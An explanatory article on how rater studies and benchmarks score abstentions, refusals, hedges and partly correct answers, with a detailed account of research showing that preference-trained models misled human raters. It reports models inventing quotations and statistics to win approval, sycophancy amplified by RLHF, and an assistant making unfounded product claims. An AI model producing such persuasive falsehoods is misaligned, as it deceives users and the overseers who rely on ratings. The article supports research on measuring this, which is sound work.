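# How to count refusals, hedges and partly correct answers in rater studies of language models

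## What rater studies measure and which answers fit neither category

In a rater study of a language model, people judge the model's answers, and researchers compare those judgements with a reference set of correct answers. Developers use people's preferences to help train models and people's ratings to help check whether the training worked. Both uses depend on people recognising wrong answers. Researchers run rater studies to test whether people do, and in particular to find out whether a round of training made a model's answers better or only more convincing.

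Rater studies usually sort answers into correct and incorrect, but some replies fit neither group well. A model may say it doesn't know, decline on safety grounds, add so many caveats that its answer is hard to find, or give an answer that is only partly correct. The choice of how to count these replies can alone change a reported accuracy by twenty percentage points.

### Why approval can rise when correctness does not

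Preference training means training a model on human judgements of its outputs, or on a reward that imitates those judgements. Usually, a human rater or another language model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers may then fit a reward model, a second program that scores responses roughly as the raters would, and train the language model to score well. Alternatively, they may adjust the language model directly towards the chosen responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, uses a reward model.

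Raters mark what they prefer, which depends only partly on truth, and nothing in this procedure checks whether a response is true. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, collects earlier findings that raters also favor length, lists, bold text, links, emojis, and agreement with the user's views. According to the evidence it cites, much of the measured gain from preference training is due to length.

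Training can also amplify a taste that raters hold only mildly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's false belief. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, the probability of a reply y after training is proportional to

p(y) × e^(β·r(y)),

where p(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with some false belief in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the other 70%, and suppose the reward model scores agreement one point higher because raters liked it. With β = 1, agreement rises to 0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7), about 54%. With β = 2 it reaches 76%. The model knows exactly what it knew before. Had the reward favoured the correction by one point, agreement would have fallen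 to about 14% at β = 1, so the direction depends entirely on what the raters rewarded. The starting point matters as well: a model that agreed in only 1% of replies would end up below 3%. On real benchmark prompts, Shapira and colleagues found that the learned reward favoured agreement over correction in a nontrivial share of cases.

### How a study tells better from more convincing

A rising approval rate is ambiguous, since raters would also approve more often if the model had really improved. To find out whether it has, researchers ask the model the same questions before and after preference training and collect raters' verdicts on both sets of answers. They also need a reference verdict on each answer, called ground truth, which comes from an answer key, from a full suite of tests if the answer is a computer program, or from experts who work without a time limit.

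The raters are blind to which version of the model wrote an answer, so their expectations about the newer version cannot affect their verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, but they accept the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

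Each answer then falls into one of four cells. Approval is a rater's verdict that an answer is correct.

| | Rater approves | Rater does not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by ground truth | a: correct answer accepted | b: correct answer rejected |
| Incorrect by ground truth | c: error undetected | d: error caught |

Four rates come out of these counts, and most confusion about them is confusion about denominators.

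- Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct by ground truth, (a + b) / (a + b + c + d). It describes the model and has nothing to do with the raters.
- The false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that raters approve, c / (c + d). Correct answers do not enter it at all.
- The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that raters do not approve, b / (a + b).
- Undetected errors per question are the wrong answers that raters approve, divided by all questions asked. The numerator is c again, but the denominator includes every question, whatever the model did with it.

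A model can have a high false positive rate but few undetected errors per question. If it gets 2 of 200 questions wrong and raters mark both wrong answers as correct, its false positive rate is 100%, but only 1% of questions end in an undetected error. The false positive rate measures how hard the model's errors are to spot. The rate of undetected errors per question is more useful to someone who wants to know how often they will end up with a wrong answer.

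The rates also fit together. Over any fixed set of answers,

approval rate = accuracy × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate.

If approval rises after training while accuracy and the false negative rate stay the same, the false positive rate must have risen. Researchers look for this pattern when they suspect that a model has become more convincing without becoming better. The inference is no more reliable than the sorting of answers into correct and incorrect, because accuracy and both error rates depend on that sorting.

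### Replies that the two-by-two table has no place for

Suppose a model is asked, "What is the most paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day, and how long must they leave between doses?" The answer key lists 4 grams and at least four hours. A committed answer presents one answer as correct, such as "4 grams, at least four hours apart" or "6 grams, an hour apart." Comparing these with the key is enough to mark the first right and the second wrong.

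An abstention gives no answer, as in "I don't know." A refusal is an abstention for policy or safety reasons, as in "My guidelines don't allow me to give advice on doses." A hedge gives one or more answers with caveats that weaken the commitment, as in "Probably 4 grams, possibly 3, and I think four hours, but do check." A partly correct answer meets some requirements and fails others, as in "4 grams, at least one hour apart."

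None of these answers is easy to classify. "I don't know" makes no claim about paracetamol, so it neither matches nor contradicts the key. The hedge contains the right figures, but it is unclear whether a reader would come away knowing them. The partly correct answer gives the right daily limit, but following the whole answer could still cause harm.

Papers also draw the lines between these kinds of reply in different places. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts non-compliant replies by the reason the model gives. Its categories include claims to lack knowledge, access or ability; appeals to the model's rules; and appeals to the wrongness of the request. It judges compliance by what a reply delivers, so a reply that declines and then states the full dose counts as full compliance. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention,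 defines abstention much more broadly, as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty and offering conflicting conclusions. It calls a reply that declines and then guesses a partial abstention. By that standard, the hedge about paracetamol is partway to an abstention, though a rater who follows the answer key more strictly might mark it correct.

Preference training can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model, Llama-3-8b, as a shopping assistant. In some scenarios the assistant had no information about the product feature the customer wanted. It acknowledged this 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards, while positive claims about the unknown feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. A study that compared the model's answers in these scenarios before and after training would therefore be comparing a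 set made up mostly of abstentions with a set that has few.

### The same abstention as an error and as a success

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine historical facts that they know one at a time, such as the dates of several inventions. The prompt tells the model to reply with a fixed phrase for insufficient evidence if it is genuinely uncertain, but the annotation guidelines score that reply as incorrect for any real-world fact from before the model's training cutoff. The phrase counts as correct only if the model could not possibly know the answer, as with questions about made-up people. Incomplete answers also count as incorrect, such as a year when the question asked for a month and a year.

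That rule is in tension with that prompt, but it is sensible because the main analysis covers questions whose component facts the model has already shown it knows. An abstention there is a failure to use that knowledge. Yu and colleagues classified 251 failures from two related test sets, and 27 were abstentions of this sort.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) defines accuracy as a correct answer or a correct abstention. In one experiment, only 10 of the 50 items came with enough undisputed context to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, abstained on 82% of the items and scored 98% accuracy. That works out to 9 correct answers, 40 correct abstentions, and one incorrect abstention on an answerable item. If every abstention counted as incorrect, the same 50 replies would have an accuracy of 18%.

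In a follow-up test, Hintsanen counted abstentions as correct on real-world questions, the kind on which Yu and colleagues count them as incorrect. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions, and supplied no context with them. Any response other than an abstention counted as a hallucination, so GPT-4o, which answered all 100 questions when not instructed to abstain, scored 0% whether or not its answers were true. Hintsanen states that the test measures abstention and not factual accuracy, and the rule makes sense for a system that should answer only from supplied documents. But a reader who compared the two papers' accuracy scores would be comparing a measure of knowledge with a measure of how often a model abstains.

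Judges following the same guidelines can disagree in the same way. Yu and colleagues had a human annotator check the verdicts of their automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 50 questions about invented entities, the human accepted the tested model's reply and the automatic judge rejected it 46 times, because the model had abstained and the answer key gave a fictional name. On some questions about real-world facts, the automatic judge instead accepted an abstention that the human marked wrong.

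Another of their checks shows how the choice of rule can change a conclusion. They put 122 questions to one model under three prompt formats. As they removed instructions from the standard prompt, accuracy out of all 122 questions fell from 26.2% to 19.7% and then 15.6%, while abstentions rose from 3.3% to 25.4% and then 45.9%. Accuracy on only the questions the model answered works out at roughly 27%, 26% and 29%. The last figure is rougher than the others because the plain-text format made answers harder to extract, but there is little sign that the attempted answers got worse.

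### One set of verdicts under three codings

These invented counts illustrate the effect on raters' measured performance. A model receives 200 questions before preference training. It answers 100 correctly and 60 wrongly and abstains on the other 40, so its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. The raters approve 80 of the correct answers, 24 of the wrong ones and none of the abstentions. A study would later compare these results with those of the trained model.

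| Reply | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong answer | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Abstention | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Binary coding counts every answer that is not fully correct, including abstentions, as incorrect. Attempted-only coding drops abstentions before computing accuracy, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, but still divides the number of undetected errors by all 200 questions. A more generous researcher might group all 40 abstentions with the correct answers as acceptable.

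| Coding | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Undetected errors per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100/200 = 50% | 24/100 = 24% | 20/100 = 20% | 24/200 = 12% |
| Attempted-only | 100/160 = 62.5% | 24/60 = 40% | 20/100 = 20% | 24/200 = 12% |
| Abstentions acceptable | 140/200 = 70% | 24/60 = 40% | 60/140 = 42.9% | 24/200 = 12% |

The raters approved 24 of the 60 answers that could have misled them, or 40%. Binary coding adds 40 abstentions to the errors and counts each one as an error caught, although it takes no skill to see that "I don't know" is not the right answer. This lowers the approval rate to 24% and makes the raters look fairly alert.

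Counting abstentions as acceptable leaves the false positive rate at 40% and more than doubles the false negative rate. The 40 abstentions now count as correct, so the raters' failure to approve them adds 40 errors to the 20 they made by rejecting correct answers. This seems unfair to the raters, because they judged whether each reply gave the correct answer but are scored on whether it was reasonable. A researcher who wants to credit abstentions should probably ask raters both questions.

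The 70% figure also holds only if the model was right to abstain every time. The formula for accuracy with abstention in the survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues gives credit for an abstention only if a human has labelled the question as one where the model should abstain. If 10 of the 40 abstentions were on such questions, accuracy would be 110/200, or 55%. If none were, it would be 50%, the same as the binary figure.

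The rate of undetected errors per question stays at 12% however abstentions are classified, because there are still 24 approved wrong answers among the 200 questions.

A few pairs of answers that are hard to rate can change the result of a comparison. In the human evaluation of *MARO* (2026), a question-answering system for Korean policy reports, six reviewers compared pairs of answers while looking at the reference answer. One reviewer marked eight pairs as impossible to assess. Without those eight, one system led the other on correctness by 0.142, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.283. After the reviewer rated them again, the lead was 0.117, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.258, which includes zero.

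## Counting every answer that is not fully correct as incorrect

Binary coding counts abstentions and partly correct answers as wrong. In the invented example, this made the raters look better at catching errors than they were. Researchers still use binary coding widely, and there is a good case for it.

### Why an abstention might count as a failure

People usually ask a question because they need the answer, and binary coding measures how often a model provides it. If a carer asks a model how much paracetamol is safe and gets "I don't know" in reply, they still have to ring a pharmacist, just as they would after noticing that the model's answer was wrong.

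The comparison does not hold if nobody notices the wrong answer. A carer who wrongly believes that six grams is safe is worse off than one who got no answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. The argument for binary coding is therefore strongest where something catches wrong answers before they do damage, as when a programmer runs all generated code through tests. For that programmer, a program that fails the tests is about as bad as no program at all, and one that works on most inputs but crashes on the rest may be no more useful.

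Binary coding also keeps every question in the denominator of accuracy. Suppose a model answers only the 10 easiest of 200 questions and gets them all right. Its accuracy is 100% on the questions it attempted but 5% on all 200. A model cannot raise the second figure by avoiding hard questions. A study that asks the same 200 questions before and after preference training also divides by 200 both times.

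Kalai and colleagues give a real case where the denominator matters. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy out of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. It makes GPT-5-mini look twice as good as o4-mini, although GPT-5-mini answered fewer than one question in six correctly. Binary coding puts o4-mini slightly ahead, which fairly describes how often each model answered correctly, but it doesn't show that o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini.

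Binary coding is also a poor measure of the two models' knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini abstained on just 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Most of the original gap arose because o4-mini guessed more often. Researchers who want to measure knowledge with binary accuracy should probably tell the model to guess.

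Binary coding is also easier to apply because coders don't have to separate hedges from committed answers. To do that, they would have to decide how much weight a "probably" carries, and two coders may well decide differently. Under binary coding, they only need to compare the reply with the answer key or run the tests. Some judgement remains, since a reply may name two candidate answers or write 3/2 where the key has 1.5. Many benchmarks leave such comparisons to another language model, and these automatic judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

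### The usual rule in benchmarks

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) checked how ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards grade replies such as "I don't know". Nine of the ten use binary grading and give these replies no credit.

The nine benchmarks score answers in different ways. GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR use multiple-choice questions or require answers to match the key exactly. Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH compare the model's final answer with a reference solution, and Humanity's Last Exam uses both methods. SWE-bench has the model repair real software and then runs tests on it, so a bad repair scores the same as a statement that the model can't make one. IFEval uses a program to check whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas.

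The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that does not meaningfully help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors should get 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented facts.

An answer key can also list an abstention as the correct answer. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias outside the ten, a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to answer which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, so binary coding gives that reply full credit. Binary coding marks an abstention as incorrect only when the key lists a different answer.

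Kalai and colleagues object to binary grading because it never rewards a model for abstaining. Their survey shows how popular leaderboards graded answers in mid-2025, but it is little evidence of whether the practice is wise. The survey matters for rater studies because they need ground truth for hundreds of answers, and the easiest way to get it is to use an existing benchmark that has an answer key or a set of tests. Studies that do this tend to adopt the benchmark's binary rule as well.

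### How Wen and colleagues coded answers and verdicts

The leading rater study with this coding, by Wen and colleagues, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. It covered two tasks and took about 150 hours of human evaluation.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each question originally had four options, and three to five people working without a time limit had decided which was correct. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct option and the wrong option with the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Its answer counted as correct if it chose the right option, whatever the quality of the argument.

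The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. One that failed a single test counted the same as one that failed them all, though the wrong programs in the study varied considerably in how many tests they passed.

Wen and colleagues started with two small open models of about 7 billion parameters each, which they had fine-tuned to imitate human answers. They then trained two versions of the reading model. They trained one with a task-specific reward model, built from people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages, and the other with a general reward model, built from the preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena between pairs of replies.

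For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to build a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters checked programs. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between human verdicts. Passing the full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

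Thirty-five raters judged the reading answers. They were native English speakers recruited through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had three minutes per question with the passage in view. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 people for the reading answers and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who did badly in a training round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The final raters were therefore probably harder to fool than the original recruits.

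Raters gave their confidence that the model was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only 75% and 100% counted as approval. The midpoint, labelled on screen as being unsure, counted as non-approval. An unsure rating on a wrong answer therefore had the same effect on the false positive rate as catching the error, and an unsure rating on a correct answer added to the false negative rate. Other ways of coding doubt would give different rates.

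Like the model, the raters had an incentive to commit to an answer. For each program, they earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict with 75% confidence and $2 for an unsure verdict. A wrong verdict earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 from a fully confident guess, $3 from a guess at 75% confidence and $2 from admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues say they wanted to discourage raters from choosing the midpoint, "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence levels as real probabilities.

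### Which questions the rates cover

In each setting, raters judged both models' answers to 250 questions, and no rater saw the same question twice. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of these from questions that both models got right or both got wrong, balancing the two groups. The other 50 were questions that only one model got right.

This gives plenty of direct comparisons, but the mix is artificial, so the researchers reweighted the verdicts before they calculated accuracy, approval and the raters' error rate. Suppose that across a whole benchmark both models fail on 65% of problems, both succeed on 15%, and only one succeeds on 20%. Suppose also that raters approve a model's answers to 80 of the 100 sampled problems that both got right, 30 of the 100 that both got wrong and 25 of the 50 on which they differed. The plain approval rate is 135/250, or 54%. Weighting each group by its true share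 gives

0.15 × 80% + 0.65 × 30% + 0.20 × 50% = 41.5%.

The unweighted figure is too high because the sample contains far more jointly solved problems than the benchmark does.

For the false positive rate, Wen and colleagues used only questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise the rates before and after training would describe errors on different questions, and one set of errors might be easier to spot. The restriction works less well when models can abstain, because an abstention also counts as getting the question wrong. The restriction also leaves only about 100 questions in each setting. If each answer received one independent verdict, the changes in the false positive rate would have a margin of error of roughly ±13 percentage points.

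### What changed after training

Approval rose in all three settings, while accuracy barely changed. The raters' error rate in this table is the share of all their verdicts that did not match ground truth.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
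| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Before training, raters approved between 30% and 50% of the wrong answers. After training, they approved about half of the wrong programs and at least two thirds of the wrong answers to reading questions. In the task-specific setting, their verdicts were wrong more than half the time, even though they could read the passage.

The table also gives an estimate of undetected errors per question, which does not depend on the questions that both models got wrong. Approvals are made up of correct answers accepted and errors undetected. Mistaken verdicts are made up of correct answers rejected and errors undetected. Adding the two gives all the correct answers plus twice the undetected errors, so

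undetected errors per question = (approval rate + raters' error rate − accuracy) / 2.

If accuracy did not change, undetected errors rose by half the sum of the other two increases, which is about 11 points for reading with the task-specific reward, 8 points with the general reward and 14 points for programming. Each point of increase in accuracy lowers these figures by half a point. They are smaller than the increases in the false positive rate, but a user would still believe a wrong answer on roughly one more question in ten.

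Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters could explain the results. The error rate rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific setting, 76% in the general setting and 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in all three settings, but only barely in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten raters. Raters also didn't try less hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both with and without the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

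The raters' comments suggest that after training, the arguments for wrong options were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more plausible. Before training, an argument might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other. The incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after training, and some passed every test a rater wrote.

As a further check, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Raters judged these models' answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the rewards that imitated human judgement.

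The reading raters chose "unsure" more often in this arm. The reward had depended only on the chosen option, so training did not push the model to improve its arguments, and raters generally found them unconvincing. Because an unsure verdict counts as non-approval, some of the raters' apparent resistance to wrong answers may have been just doubt. The programming raters became more confident, and their confidence matched their success more closely.

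### Ignorance under a forced choice

The reading model could not abstain and had to pick A or B and defend its choice. Raters saw the two options and said which they thought was correct, and their verdict counted as approval if it matched the model's choice with enough confidence. Approval could not have been measured this way if the model had replied "I can't tell", because there would have been no choice for the verdict to match.

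Having a committed answer in every reply is a strength in a study that uses binary coding, because no abstentions can inflate the number of errors that raters seem to catch. Attempted-only coding would give the same rates. The higher false positive rates on the reading task therefore cannot be a side effect of the model abstaining less after training, as they could be in a study that let it abstain.

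The drawback is that a model has to present a confident argument even when it lacks the knowledge to answer. On a question about open-access journals, for example, both models chose the wrong option, which was that redirecting funds would bring publishers more money. The untrained model gave a loose general argument. The trained one invented quotations full of statistics about the economic benefits of open access, and a rater approved the answer because of them. Neither model could reply "I don't know", so the study cannot show whether either would have, or whether preference training made that reply less likely. The programming task did not offer two fixed options, but it also required a program every time, and a reply without one could not pass the tests.

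A forced choice between two options also gives ignorance a respectable score. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2.

On questions with two options, a model that knows none of the answers scores 50% by guessing, and one that knows a fifth of them scores 60%. If the second model instead abstained whenever it didn't know, it would score 20% under binary coding. Guessing triples its score, but the guesses don't help the user, who could toss a coin instead. They may even harm the user if each comes with a persuasive argument.

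A wrong answer can leave a user worse off than an abstention, which weakens the claim that the two are equally bad because neither gives the user what they needed. On a two-option question, a user who is told "I don't know" still has an even chance of guessing right, while a user who believes a well-argued wrong answer will choose the wrong option.

### The dispute over the training setup

A dispute centred on how much information the reading model had. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and reran part of the training. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR blog track, 2026) that the code cut off the stories after a few hundred tokens. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that the shortened one no longer contained enough to answer the question in about 86 to 88% of cases.

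The reward models saw the question, the options and the model's argument but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. A model trained this way had a clear incentive to become more persuasive but little opportunity to become more accurate. Even if it answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest, it would reach only about 56 or 57% on the shortened stories. If it could have abstained and had done so whenever the story was too short, binary coding would have scored it at 12 to 14%.

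When the critics ran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The model Wen and colleagues released from before this stage of training already chose B in 88.5% of cases. A model that always picks one letter is right about half the time if the correct options are evenly spread, so an accuracy near 50% is almost no evidence of whether it has read the story.

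The critics then corrected the setup for the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so the model was now earning it at least partly by answering correctly.

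The critics also tried the new model and prompts with the stories shortened again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from using the full stories. Accuracy had fallen as the reward rose in their rerun of the original code, but it did not fall here, so the new model or the new prompts must have made some difference too. The critics did not separate their effects.

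The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics did not retrain the programming model but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in this task.

When the critics first posted their findings online in December 2025, the original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They said they wanted to simulate imperfect supervision, and that people with little time cannot check a long article against every answer. They also said they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software often truncates texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones.

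This defends the reward models better than it defends the shortened stories. A reward model without the passage crudely simulates a hurried rater, though the raters in this study did have the passage. Shortening the story for the model under training does not simulate anything about raters. It leaves the model unable to answer most of the questions, while the forced-choice format still requires an answer.

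The two sides also disagree about whether all this was standard practice, as the original paper by Wen and colleagues claimed. The critics say the paper never mentions these features of the setup. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists what each model received, and the reward model's list omits the passage. But the list for the model under training omits it too, even though that model did receive a shortened story, so few readers could have worked out the real setup.

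Raters approved more of the wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones, and the critique does not change that result. It does cast doubt on how often ordinary preference training would produce such models, at least for reading questions. The critics did not rerun the human study or the setting with the task-specific reward. They expect that setting to have the same faults, because its reward model was also trained without the stories. Their corrected model still gets 28% of its answers wrong, and no raters have judged how convincing those answers are.

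## Leaving abstentions out and judging only attempted answers

The best argument for attempted-only coding is that a persuasion study measures how often people believe wrong answers, and "I don't know" gives a rater nothing to believe. Such a study should therefore count only replies that assert something. This avoids the problem in the 200-question example, where binary coding made the raters' false positive rate look too low.

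Dropping abstentions can also reveal a difference between models that binary coding misses. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark about entities in a database of linked facts, labels each response as aligned with the entity's description, hallucinated or abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave an aligned response 38.8% of the time, so binary accuracy ranks them equal. But Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% of questions and Llama on 30.0%, because Llama abstained far more often. Among the questions each model attempted, accuracy works out to 56% for Llama and 40% for Gemma. Most users would prefer Llama, since it gave as many right answers and about half as many wrong ones.

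### Selective prediction

Engineers faced the same choice with pattern recognition systems long before language models. Rejecting doubtful cases reduces mistakes but leaves more cases undecided. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes this trade-off and gives an optimum rule for rejecting cases. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) restates the rule as answering only when the probability of being correct exceeds a threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of cases.

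El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, a later statement of the theory, describe such a system by its coverage and its risk. Risk is the error rate among the cases it accepts. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes both in terms of counts. If a model gives C correct answers and E wrong ones to N questions,

coverage = (C + E) / N and risk = E / (C + E).

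Attempted-only accuracy is therefore 1 minus the risk.

To see how the two are related, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives a confidence for each answer, and a program withholds every answer whose confidence is below a threshold. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Lowest confidence released | Answers released | Correct | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
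| 90% | 20 | 19 | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 50 | 43 | 50% | 14% |
| 40% | 80 | 58 | 80% | 27.5% |
| 0% | 100 | 62 | 100% | 38% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The model's attempted-only accuracy ranges from 62% to 95% depending on the threshold, even though its knowledge is the same in every row. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) start with the risk a user will tolerate and look for the greatest coverage within that limit. A user who accepts a 15% error rate would get about half of this model's answers.

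Sources differ on the curve's value at zero coverage, where a system rejects everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener say that a system can trivially achieve zero risk this way, while *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* treats the risk as undefined because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that, in the worst case, rejecting everything is the only way to guarantee no errors for some common classifiers.

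### SimpleQA and its successors

One of the main scores for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, is accuracy on attempted questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates SimpleQA's three grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst).

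- A correct reply contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- An incorrect reply contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect.
- A reply is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. Examples are "I don't know" and a suggestion to search the internet.

"Overall correct" is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and "correct given attempted" is the share of attempted questions that it gets right. The F-score combines them as their harmonic mean. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted, it simplifies to

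F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

An abstention therefore adds half as much to the F-score's denominator as a wrong answer does. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 19% of all questions right, but 80% of those it attempts, has roughly the same F-score.

The F-score still rewards guessing. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the denominator whether the guess is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30% gains by guessing even when it is only 16% sure. This threshold is lower than the 50% that Wei and colleagues warn about. They mention a fixed penalty for wrong answers as a way to remove the incentive to guess.

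In their own results, the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on the measure. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 28.9%, but Claude didn't attempt 35.0% of them, compared with only 1.0% for GPT-4o. Among attempted questions, Claude was correct on 44.5% and GPT-4o on about 38.6%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4% to 35.0%.

Those models are now old, and later researchers have changed both the questions and the grading. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They corrected or removed faulty answers and thinned out repetitive questions, including 119 on when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The original grading prompt included an example of a reply that lists several candidates without settling on one, and marked it as incorrect. The new prompt marks such a reply as not attempted.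 This change alone can raise a model's attempted-only accuracy, because it removes unsuccessful replies from the denominator, but it doesn't affect accuracy out of all questions.

| Model on SimpleQA Verified | Attempted | Correct out of all | Correct out of attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3% |

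Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh of the thirteen models by F-score. It would have ranked second by accuracy on attempted questions, although it correctly answered fewer than one in five questions overall.

Benchmark operators have since handled abstentions in opposite ways. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the test and reports the plain share of correct answers. Before August 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page. The group then began telling models to give their best guess and that wrong answers carried no penalty. Among the models it retested, average abstention fell from 15% to under 1%, so binary and attempted-only accuracy are now nearly equal. A rater study could use the same instruction, but it would then measure how convincing a model's guesses are, including guesses the model would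 not normally offer.

The testing company Artificial Analysis instead tells models to answer only if they are confident. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 specialist questions and adds a fourth grade for partly correct answers. At launch, the most accurate model answered 39% of all questions correctly. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), even though that version drops questions that had become too easy.

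### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models on a web page accompanying their September 2025 paper. The last column can be calculated from the others.

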